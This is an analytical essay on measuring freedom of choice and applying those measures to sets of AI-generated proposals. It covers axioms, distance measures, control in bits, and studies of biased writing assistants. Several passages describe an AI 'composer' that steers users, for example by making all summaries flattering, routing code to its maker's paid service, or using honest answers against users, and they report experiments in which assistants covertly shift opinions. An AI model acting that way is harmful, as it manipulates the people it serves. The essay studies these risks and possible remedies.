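Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". It gives the same score to a train and a red car as to a blue car and a red car, although the first pair lets someone avoid driving and the second offers only a choice of colour. It would also rank ten exact-match versions of the duplicate-customer function above three functions that each treat "J. Smith" differently.

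### Which axiom to give up

Pattanaik and Xu blame independence, because it leaves out how a new option relates to the ones already there. The red car is nearly a copy of the blue car, so adding it to the blue car should increase choice less than adding it to the train.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, attributes the problem more to the axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom. He keeps that axiom and weakens the other two. An extra option must never reduce freedom, and adding the same option to two sets may make them equal but must never reverse which one offers more freedom. The only rankings that satisfy all three axioms count options up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of three, for example, options beyond the third add no freedom.

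A ceiling of three resembles some toolmakers' advice to run two or three coding agents, but it doesn't reward variety, because three near-copies reach it just as three different approaches do. Even under Foster's weaker form of independence, if the train and the blue car tie on their own, then the train and the red car together must tie with the red and blue cars together. Making variety count requires giving up more than Foster does, or dropping the assumption that all single-option sets are equal.

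### Adding variety to the count

Pattanaik and Xu themselves fix this in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000) by counting groups of similar options. Someone first decides which pairs are similar. The score is then the smallest number of groups the set can be divided into so that all the options in each group are similar to one another. The two cars score one, and the train and the red car score two. Ten exact-match functions would score one, and the three approaches to duplicates would score three.

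This measure handles copies well but treats all other differences as equally large. Van Hees (2004) objects in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that a blue train differs much less from a red bus than from a glass of red wine, yet both pairs score two.

He also discusses two measures of how widely the options spread. Marlies Ahlert uses the region that the options enclose, and Eckehard Rosenbaum uses the distance between the two options farthest apart. By both measures, a country that allows only the two extreme opinions on a left–right political scale has as much freedom of speech as one that also allows everything in between. Ahlert accepts this result, arguing that the extremes are what matter for free speech. It is harder to accept for proposals. If one proposed function deletes only exact copies and another merges everyone with the same surname, most developers would want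 something in between.

van Hees then tries to repair independence itself. Under his version, if two sets give equal freedom, a new option adds more to the set it is farther from. If one set is already ahead, it stays ahead when the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. He needs a way to measure the distance from an option to a whole set, and the obvious one is the distance to the nearest member.

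This leads to a contradiction with just four evenly spaced opinions, numbered 1 to 4. A person who may express only opinion 1 has as much freedom as one who may express only opinion 4. Now add opinions 2 and 3 to both sets:

- Suppose 3 comes first. It is two steps from 1 but only one step from 4, so {1, 3} gives more freedom than {3, 4}. Opinion 2 is then one step from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} gives more freedom than {2, 3, 4}.
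- Suppose 2 comes first. It is two steps from 4 but only one from 1, so {2, 4} gives more freedom than {1, 2}. Opinion 3 is then one step from each set, so {2, 3, 4} gives more freedom than {1, 2, 3}.

The final sets are the same, but their ranking depends on the order in which the opinions arrived. Van Hees finds similar contradictions when he uses the distance to the farthest member or a mixture of the nearest and farthest distances.

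Adding up a new option's distances to every member of the set avoids the contradiction but can reward near-copies. Suppose a set has options at 1 and 11. A new option at 6 adds 5 + 5 = 10, while a near-copy at 0.9 adds 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2. When van Hees adds a rule to stop near-copies from scoring higher, the contradictions return.

These results rule out the simplest plan, which was to keep most of Pattanaik and Xu's reasoning and give each new option credit for its distance from the rest. Measuring variety in other ways may still be possible. Van Hees points to work by Bossert and colleagues, who use the distance to the nearest member but a weaker form of independence, and by Nehring and Puppe, who start from the attributes that the options have. For the customer list, such attributes might include "merges near-matches" and "asks a human to check".

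### A line from 0 to 12

A different approach starts with everything the person might want. Pick a possible option at random, find the most similar one on offer, and note how far apart they are. The average of these distances is how much the person can expect to compromise, and a smaller average means more freedom of choice. If *A* is the set on offer and *d*(*x*, *a*) is the distance between a possible option *x* and an offered option *a*, the measure is the average over all *x* of

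min *d*(*x*, *a*), taken over all *a* in *A*

Suppose the possible outcomes, such as summaries of a report from shortest to longest, are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 12. One system shows three proposals, at 2, 6 and 10. Each proposal is the nearest one for a stretch of the line four units long. No outcome is more than 2 units from its nearest proposal, and the average distance is 1.

Another system shows ten proposals spread evenly between 9 and 10. Three-quarters of the possible wants lie below 9 and are on average 4.5 away from 9, which contributes 3.4 to the average distance. The wants above 10 contribute almost 0.2 and those between 9 and 10 almost nothing, so the average distance is about 3.5. Ranked by count, this set beats the set of three proposals, but the set of three is much better by distance.

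The benefit of extra proposals also falls quickly under this measure. The best placement of *k* proposals on this line leaves an average distance of 3/*k*. Going from one proposal to three reduces it from 3 to 1, while going from three to ten reduces it only from 1 to 0.3. The seven extra proposals still help, but each reduces the distance much less for the time it takes to read.

Because the measure gives every set a number, it can't produce contradictory rankings like those above. But it doesn't treat all single-option sets as equal. One proposal at 6 gives an average distance of 3, while one at 0 gives 6. One proposal at 6 also scores better than the ten between 9 and 10, although it offers no choice. The measure seems to capture how well a set represents what people might want, which isn't quite the same as how much choice they have.

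### What the example assumes

This measure requires knowing the whole range of possibilities. If the system counts only summaries between 9 and 10 as possible, its ten proposals have an average distance of about 0.03, and the set looks almost perfect. If the range left out flagging duplicates for a human to check, a set of duplicate-customer functions would look better than it is. The composer often sets the range, and it may have aims of its own.

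People also have to agree on how much worse a proposal becomes with distance. The average treats a proposal 2 units away as twice as bad as one 1 unit away, but some people may accept anything within a certain distance and reject everything else. If they accept anything within 0.5, the three proposals satisfy 25% of possible wants and the ten satisfy 17%. If they accept only proposals within 0.1, the three satisfy 5% and the ten satisfy 10%. The ten satisfy more wants whenever the limit is below 0.25, because the three then cover only short stretches of the line. A few different proposals therefore suit people who can accept something roughly right or can easily edit it.

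The assumption that a person is equally likely to want any point on the line matters just as much. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that the person wants something between 9 and 10, and otherwise they could want anything on the line.

| Proposals shown | Average distance, wants spread evenly | Average distance, 90% of wants between 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One at 6 | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| Three at 2, 6 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
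| Ten between 9 and 10 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| Three at 3, 9.25 and 9.75 | 1.40 | 0.25 |

Now the ten similar proposals serve the person better than the three spread along the line, as they do whenever the chance that the person wants something between 9 and 10 is above about 84%. The chance may well be that high for a person who has already asked for a long summary, and showing them a very short one for variety would waste a place.

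The three proposals in the last row, however, do better than the ten because they are placed according to the person's likely wants. Two are where the person probably wants them, and one is elsewhere in case that guess is wrong. This advantage depends on the system being right about the wants. If they are in fact spread evenly, this set leaves an average distance of 1.4, compared with 1 for the set at 2, 6 and 10.

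### Whether the value of the options counts

Under the measures described so far, a bad option can add as much freedom as a good one. The economist Amartya Sen thinks this is a mistake. Barberà and colleagues quote his example of going home from the office when he can only walk, compared with when he can only hop on one leg. The axiom about single-option sets requires his effective freedom to be equal in both cases, which he finds absurd.

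Peter Jones and Robert Sugden tried to take value into account without relying on one person's tastes. In their account, also described by Barberà and colleagues, a new option adds freedom only if some reasonable person in that position would prefer it to everything else in the set. This rule conflicts with the same axiom. Under the rule, being able to walk or hop gives more freedom than hopping alone but the same freedom as walking alone, so the two single-option sets can't be equal.

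Foster's treatment of uncertain preferences explains part of the disagreement. He describes a graduate, Jill, who is choosing a career. If everyone knows she will prefer civil engineering, the chance to teach adds nothing to the best result she can get. If she might prefer either, having both careers open is valuable. Foster allows for a list of preferences that a person might have. When the list has one entry, only the best option matters. When it contains every possible ranking of the options, any option could be the person's favourite, and his measure becomes a count of the options.

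By this reasoning, counting proposals makes sense when a system has no information about what the person wants and can't rule out any preference, however unusual. Most systems have some information. They can predict with fair confidence that no developer cares which of ten variable names a function uses, but with less confidence what the developer wants done about "J. Smith".

van Hees takes the other side. He thinks preferences matter to how valuable someone's freedom is, but not to how much of it they have. Consider a government that bans a religion nobody currently wants to join. It has plausibly taken away some freedom even though no one's plans have changed. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that some of these disputes come from confusing freedom with freedom of choice, since a person can gain one without gaining the other.

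Measuring variety without making value judgments is hard, though. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, notes that variety seems to depend on whether options differ significantly. Someone has to decide which differences are significant, and that depends on the task, since a spelling change that is trivial in an email can break a program.

Measuring choice by people's current preferences can hide a loss of options, because people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor until the government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. A measure based on his new preferences would show no loss. Costella thinks such measures can avoid this problem if they use preferences to judge what an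 option adds to a person's ability to express their values, including by rejecting it. A developer who has seen only exact-match functions for years might likewise have come to prefer them.

Gustafsson (2019), who also devised the measure of average distance used above, doubts in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. Suppose the possible options are buying insurance, going without it, and getting it free. Reasonable people disagree about whether to buy insurance, so having that choice should be better than being forced to buy. Adding free insurance shouldn't make the choice worse. But every reasonable person prefers free insurance to the other two options, so the full set gives no more valuable choice than free insurance alone. So being forced to take free insurance gives more valuable choice than being forced to buy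 it, even though neither gives any choice.

If Gustafsson is right, choice is valuable for what it leads to. This is easy to accept for AI proposals, because most people want a good function or email, not choice for its own sake. On this view, if one proposal is obviously better than the others, the others are unnecessary. But the view doesn't settle cases like "J. Smith", where no version is best for everyone.

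Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, try to measure variety and value together. They think one way of walking to work and one way of cycling can give more freedom than ten ways of walking. They also give no credit for an option that is worse than another in every respect, such as hopping when walking is available. Their measure can be adjusted to change how much the best options count compared with the less valued ones, so two people can use the same method and still disagree about how much choice is worth.

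### From choice to control

*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) proposes a measure close to control, which is the difference a person's wants make to the outcome. It measures how much a person's strategy, their plan for what to do in each situation, determines what happens to them.

His main example is a simplified model of bus segregation in Montgomery, Alabama, in the 1950s. A Black passenger told to give up her seat could refuse, but the driver then decided whether to let her keep the seat or have her arrested. Few women dared to refuse. A count of her options would include refusing, even though she had little control over what followed.

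Rommeswinkel measures control by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If people always get the proposal they pick, and pick the one nearest to what they want, the mutual information is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the proposals, where *p* is the probability that a person picks a given proposal.

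| Proposals shown | Control, wants spread from 0 to 12 | Control, wants spread from 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One at 6 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Three at 2, 6 and 10 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Ten between 9 and 10 | 1.24 bits | 3.28 bits |

When people's wants are spread along the whole line, the three proposals give more control than the ten, because about three-quarters of people would pick the lowest of the ten even though they want different things. The single proposal at 6, which did surprisingly well on average distance, gives no control. If everyone wants something between 9 and 10, they all pick the same one of the three, and only the ten allow people who want different things to get different outcomes.

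The number of bits doesn't depend on how much the outcomes differ. Ten functions that differ only in their variable names could score more than three bits if developers had strong preferences about names. To address this, Rommeswinkel lets whoever applies the measure treat outcomes as the same when their differences don't matter to the person. If only the effect on the customer list counts, ten exact-match functions give 0 bits. Someone must again judge which differences matter.

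Measuring control this way has the advantage of accounting for mistakes, whereas measures based on the set alone assume that people find the best proposal for them. Suppose people are equally likely to want any of three things, and each has its own proposal, but they pick the right one only 80% of the time and otherwise pick either of the other two at random. Control falls from 1.58 bits to 0.66, although the set hasn't changed. If people can't tell the proposals apart and always pick at random, control falls to zero.

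## The influence of whoever composes the set

Measuring people's control by what they pick ignores how the set was composed. When a developer picks one of three functions, whoever composed the set has already excluded every other option, such as flagging duplicate customers for a human to check. The developer may not notice, because the screen doesn't show what was left out. On this view, the composer has most of the control, and the person picking makes only the last and smallest decision.

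### Take it or leave it

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power a composer can have over people who are free to refuse. Their main example is a local vote on public spending, such as a school budget. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, which Romer and Rosenthal call the status quo.

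The same reasoning applies to the earlier line of summaries, from 0 (shortest) to 12 (longest). Suppose a person has a summary at 0 and wants one at 5, while the composer wants 12, perhaps because its company charges by the word. The person will accept any summary closer to 5 than the one they have, which means anything between 0 and 10. The composer can therefore offer one just under 10, and the person will take it, although it is barely better for them than the one they had.

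| What the composer offers | What the person ends up with | Distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| One summary just under 10 | Almost 10 | Almost 5 |
| Ten summaries spread from 9 to 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Three summaries at 2, 6 and 10 | 6 | 1 |

Ten proposals bring the person only one unit closer to what they want than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer does, while the three proposals spread along the line bring them four units closer. But a composer who wants 12 and knows the person wants 5 has no reason to offer those three.

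The composer's power depends on how bad it is to refuse. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, voters decide whether to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more they will approve for a new one. Likewise, a person who already has a summary at 3 will refuse anything above 7, but if refusing were as bad for them as a summary 8 units from what they want, they would accept 12. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that voters can be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves them without schools. A coding assistant could do the same for its user by putting a basic working function in place before proposing anything more ambitious.

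Romer and Rosenthal assume that the composer knows what people want. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, drop that assumption and find that an unsure composer may gain by offering several proposals. Suppose the person is equally likely to want 3 or 8, and the status quo is 0. If the composer offers only 12, the person accepts half the time, for an average result of 6. If it offers only a proposal just under 6, the person always accepts, and the average is about 6. If it offers both a proposal just under 6 and one at 10, a person who wants 3 takes the first, a person who wants 8 takes the second, and the average rises to about 8.

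Under some conditions, such as when people who want small changes outnumber those who want large ones, the composer does best by offering every option between the status quo and its own favourite. Many people then get exactly what they want. However, the composer offers this range because people might refuse a single offer. An assistant that has learned from months of conversations exactly what someone will accept can go back to making one offer.

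### What a spacing rule misses

A rule could require the composer to spread its proposals out, for instance at 2, 6 and 10, but this would protect the person only on the dimension the rule covers.

Suppose the summaries describe a company and also vary in tone, from 0 for very critical to 12 for very flattering. The person's present summary is at 0 on both scales and they want 5 on both. The composer now cares only about flattery. It offers lengths of 2, 6 and 10, as the rule requires, and makes all three summaries flattering. If the person judges a summary by its straight-line distance from what they want, they will accept the one with length 6 as long as its tone is below 12, because

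√(1² + 7²) = √(5² + 5²)

If the composer had left the length at 0, it could have pushed the tone only to 10. Obeying the rule let it push the tone further, because the person liked the new length enough to accept more flattery.

Code can vary in many more ways than this. Three functions for matching customers could each treat "J. Smith" differently, yet all send the customer list to the toolmaker's own paid address-checking service. A developer comparing how the functions match customers might well not notice that they all use this service.

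### Suggestions that change what people want

In these models, people's preferences are fixed, and whoever composes the set can only limit what they get. Experiments on writing suggest that AI proposals can also change what people want.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. It showed one suggestion at a time, though writers could request another. The side the assistant argued for influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

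Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, went back to the records of 1,291 of those sessions and interviewed 19 new writers who had used a similar assistant. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had roughly four times the odds of covering it in their post. The odds were still 65% higher when the researchers counted only words people typed themselves. Part of this association probably arises because an assistant that continues a person's text tends to suggest topics they have already started on. But the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, and people given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

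The writers interviewed felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then spent their next sentences arguing with it, so the suggestion still determined their topic. As Bhat and colleagues point out, writers could choose whether to accept an idea but not which ideas they saw. This isn't always bad for the writer. One was glad to be prompted to discuss misinformation, which they wouldn't have thought of alone.

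The largest recent study is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,582 people across two experiments wrote about subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Again the suggestions appeared one at a time, at the cursor. People's opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a scale from 1 to 5. This was also true of the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced" (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News). Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

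In the first experiment, one group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and the list influenced them less than suggestions at the cursor influenced other participants. Of these writing experiments, this comes closest to testing several proposals at once. But every argument on the list favoured the same side, so the result shows little about a set that contains real disagreement. It may only mean that people resist a list more easily than a suggestion that continues their own sentence.

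Two smaller studies also used single suggestions. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), with 47 participants, a complete answer to an analytical question drew people's writing closer to the AI's, while a hint for a creative task had less effect. The tasks differed as well as the suggestions, so the smaller effect may not be due to the hint. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on suggestions after seeing an overview of the AI's supposed values. Such an overview seems more promising than a warning, but it may not protect people if their opinions shift even when they accept no suggestions.

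*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) covers a task other than writing, in which people picked personality traits for men and women. In one experiment, they first saw character descriptions that ChatGPT had built from three traits each, then picked three traits themselves. Stereotyped descriptions made their picks more stereotyped, and descriptions that went against the stereotype reversed the pattern. The bias in the descriptions carried over to people's picks even though they had several items to choose from.

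Leaving options out may matter more than how they are ordered. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked 348 people to choose at least ten films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Some saw the catalogue in random order and others in an order chosen by ChatGPT, but the order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. When a generic AI agent chose for them instead, its choices were much more popular items than their own. Order might matter more when someone wants only one email phrase and may stop at the top of the list, because people who need ten films have good reason to look through the whole catalogue.

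### Refusing the set

The simplest protection is a "none of these" button that is always available. In the first example the button adds nothing, because the person could already refuse and go back to 0. It helps only if pressing it leads to something better than the status quo, such as a new set from a different composer.

A box for writing one's own answer is a stronger limit on the composer. Suppose the system will produce whatever the person asks for, and that writing the request bothers them as much as getting a summary 2 units away from what they want. They will now refuse anything above 7 and type "make it a 5" instead. The box lowers the composer's best single offer from almost 10 to almost 7, even if the person never uses it. The easier it is to write a request, the closer the offer has to be to what the person wants.

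But a text box only helps people who already know what to write, and few people in the data-analysis experiment could name a specific alternative. A developer who has never considered flagging duplicates, for example, will not think to ask for it.

*Borrowed or kept?* (2026), an experiment on how AI help affects people's later reasoning, used a stricter version of the same idea in one condition, hiding the AI until the person had written down a position and an outline of three to five points. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the opinion experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". Writing first probably protects people's own ideas better than a box under the AI's proposals, because they haven't seen any proposals yet. But it takes effort every time, and few people would do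 it for a routine email.

### Proposals from independent systems

Another remedy is to have more than one composer. In the open agency model, which the researcher Eric Drexler proposed in 2023, some AI systems generate competing plans, separate systems criticise them, and people decide which to carry out.

How well this works depends on what the composers gain. If two companies each offer one summary and earn money only when the person picks theirs, an offer of almost 10 loses to an offer of 9, which loses to an offer of 8, and so on down to 5. If both companies earn more from long summaries no matter who writes them, neither has a reason to go lower. Systems built by different companies can also overlook the same options even when the companies have no shared interest. Jiang and colleagues found that different models often gave similar answers, so two of them might both fail to suggest flagging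 duplicates.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. They had 247 people write two short essays each, either alone or with chat feedback from one assistant (Claude or ChatGPT) or both. People with one assistant had more similar ideas than people who wrote alone (average similarity 0.748 versus 0.735). With both assistants, the average was 0.737. Essays were about equally good with one assistant as with two, but people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

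This is encouraging but not strong evidence for independent composers. The difference between one assistant and two just missed statistical significance. Kumar and colleagues also gave the two assistants different jobs, such as finding counterarguments and checking the evidence, so a single model doing both jobs might have done as well. And they measured how much the writers differed from one another, which doesn't show whether any writer got closer to the essay they wanted.

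### Letting the person name what varies

A spacing rule covers only certain dimensions, so the person could choose which ones. Someone who suspects flattery could ask for summaries that differ in tone as well as length. Writers who used Luminate could already do something like this by adding their own dimensions.

The composer then has to offer some critical summaries, but it still decides how critical they are and how well it writes them. It can meet the request by putting a weak critical summary beside a polished flattering one, which makes the flattering one look better. The number of proposals also grows quickly as dimensions are added. Covering every combination of three lengths and three tones takes nine summaries, and four dimensions with three values each take 81. Once several dimensions matter, asking the person what they want on each one is much quicker than showing them every combination.

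The remedy also has the same limitation as the text box, because people can name only dimensions they have thought of. The composer could help by listing the choices it made the same way in every proposal, such as "all three delete the duplicates". A second system would have to check the list, because the composer could hide a choice by leaving it out.

### Asking before proposing

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, a paper from May 2026, model when a generative tool should ask the user something and when it should just guess. In their model, a request leaves a number of yes-or-no preferences open. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each person departs from their group's taste on any given preference with a certain probability. The tool knows these patterns but not which group the user is in. The user's score is

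number of preferences − questions asked − wrong guesses

With ten preferences, two groups of equal size and a 10% chance that a person departs from their group's taste, a tool that asks no questions gets half the preferences wrong and scores 5. After one question, it can guess each of the other nine correctly 82% of the time, and the score rises to 7.4. A second question adds less than the penalty for asking it, so the score falls to 6.6. If people depart from their group's taste more than a third of the time, one answer says so little about the other preferences that even the first question lowers the score.

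This rule can serve people with unusual tastes badly. Suppose 90% of users belong to one group. Guessing the majority's tastes without asking scores 8.2 on average, and asking one question scores 7.4, so the tool doesn't ask. The majority then get about nine of their ten preferences, while everyone else gets about one. A composer can therefore fail some people almost completely while honestly trying to get the best average result for users.

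Park and colleagues also tried this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a penalty of 0.3 of a preference per question. Four questions gave the highest average score. When the researchers gave much more weight to the people who did worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. Answering that many questions would be tiresome, and some people would presumably give up.

The model assumes that the tool's goals match the user's. Asking users what they want is a good remedy when the composer only lacks that information, but a composer with different goals can use an honest answer against them. In the example where the person wants either 3 or 8, an unsure composer offered summaries at almost 6 and at 10, so a person who wanted 8 ended up 2 units away. If they had first told the composer that they wanted 8, it could have offered only 12, and they would have accepted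 a summary 4 units away.

Coding assistants now ask questions of this kind, usually as multiple choice. Claude's AskUserQuestion tool sends the user questions with options and can allow more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *處理批准和使用者輸入*, the Chinese version of its guide to approvals and user input, Claude writes both the questions and the options, and companies that build applications on Claude can't add their own questions to this process. Spring AI Community's *AskUserQuestionTool*, which recreates Claude's tool for other software, allows two to four options per question and accepts free text.

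Whoever writes a multiple-choice question chooses the set of answers, so it matters whether people can give a different one. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* includes an "Other" answer in every multiple-choice question. OpenClaw also always adds one, and reserves questions for decisions that belong to the user. In *Feat*, a code change to another agent's question tool, the free-text answer can be turned on or off. The sample question has it off and labels one option "Yes (Recommended)".

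These tools make it easy to give an answer that isn't among the options, and a text box can do little more than that. They don't improve the options or show what the assistant left out. A "Recommended" label may also lead people to accept the assistant's choice without reading the other options.

### The case for a narrow set

People who favour narrowing can accept all of this and reply that people want things other than control. In the wildfire game, players who could choose only among the AI's top-rated moves saved more forest than players who could make any move. Romer and Rosenthal grant a similar point about politics, noting that open majority voting can cycle through options without settling on one, whereas an official who controls the agenda always gets a decision, and with little effort.

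A set can therefore give a person a better result while giving them less control over it. Suppose the person who wants a summary at 5 doesn't know that their board will reject anything shorter than 9. The ten summaries between 9 and 10 serve them better than the three at 2, 6 and 10, from which they would have picked 6. If the composer knows about the board, narrowing the set helps the person, though telling them about the board would help as much and leave them in control.

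This reply is convincing when everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, as the wildfire players and the AI did. But a player might care most about a corner of the map that contains a village. If the AI's scores don't include the village, the system may fade out the move that would protect it. The player could then save more healthy forest than they would have alone and still lose the village.
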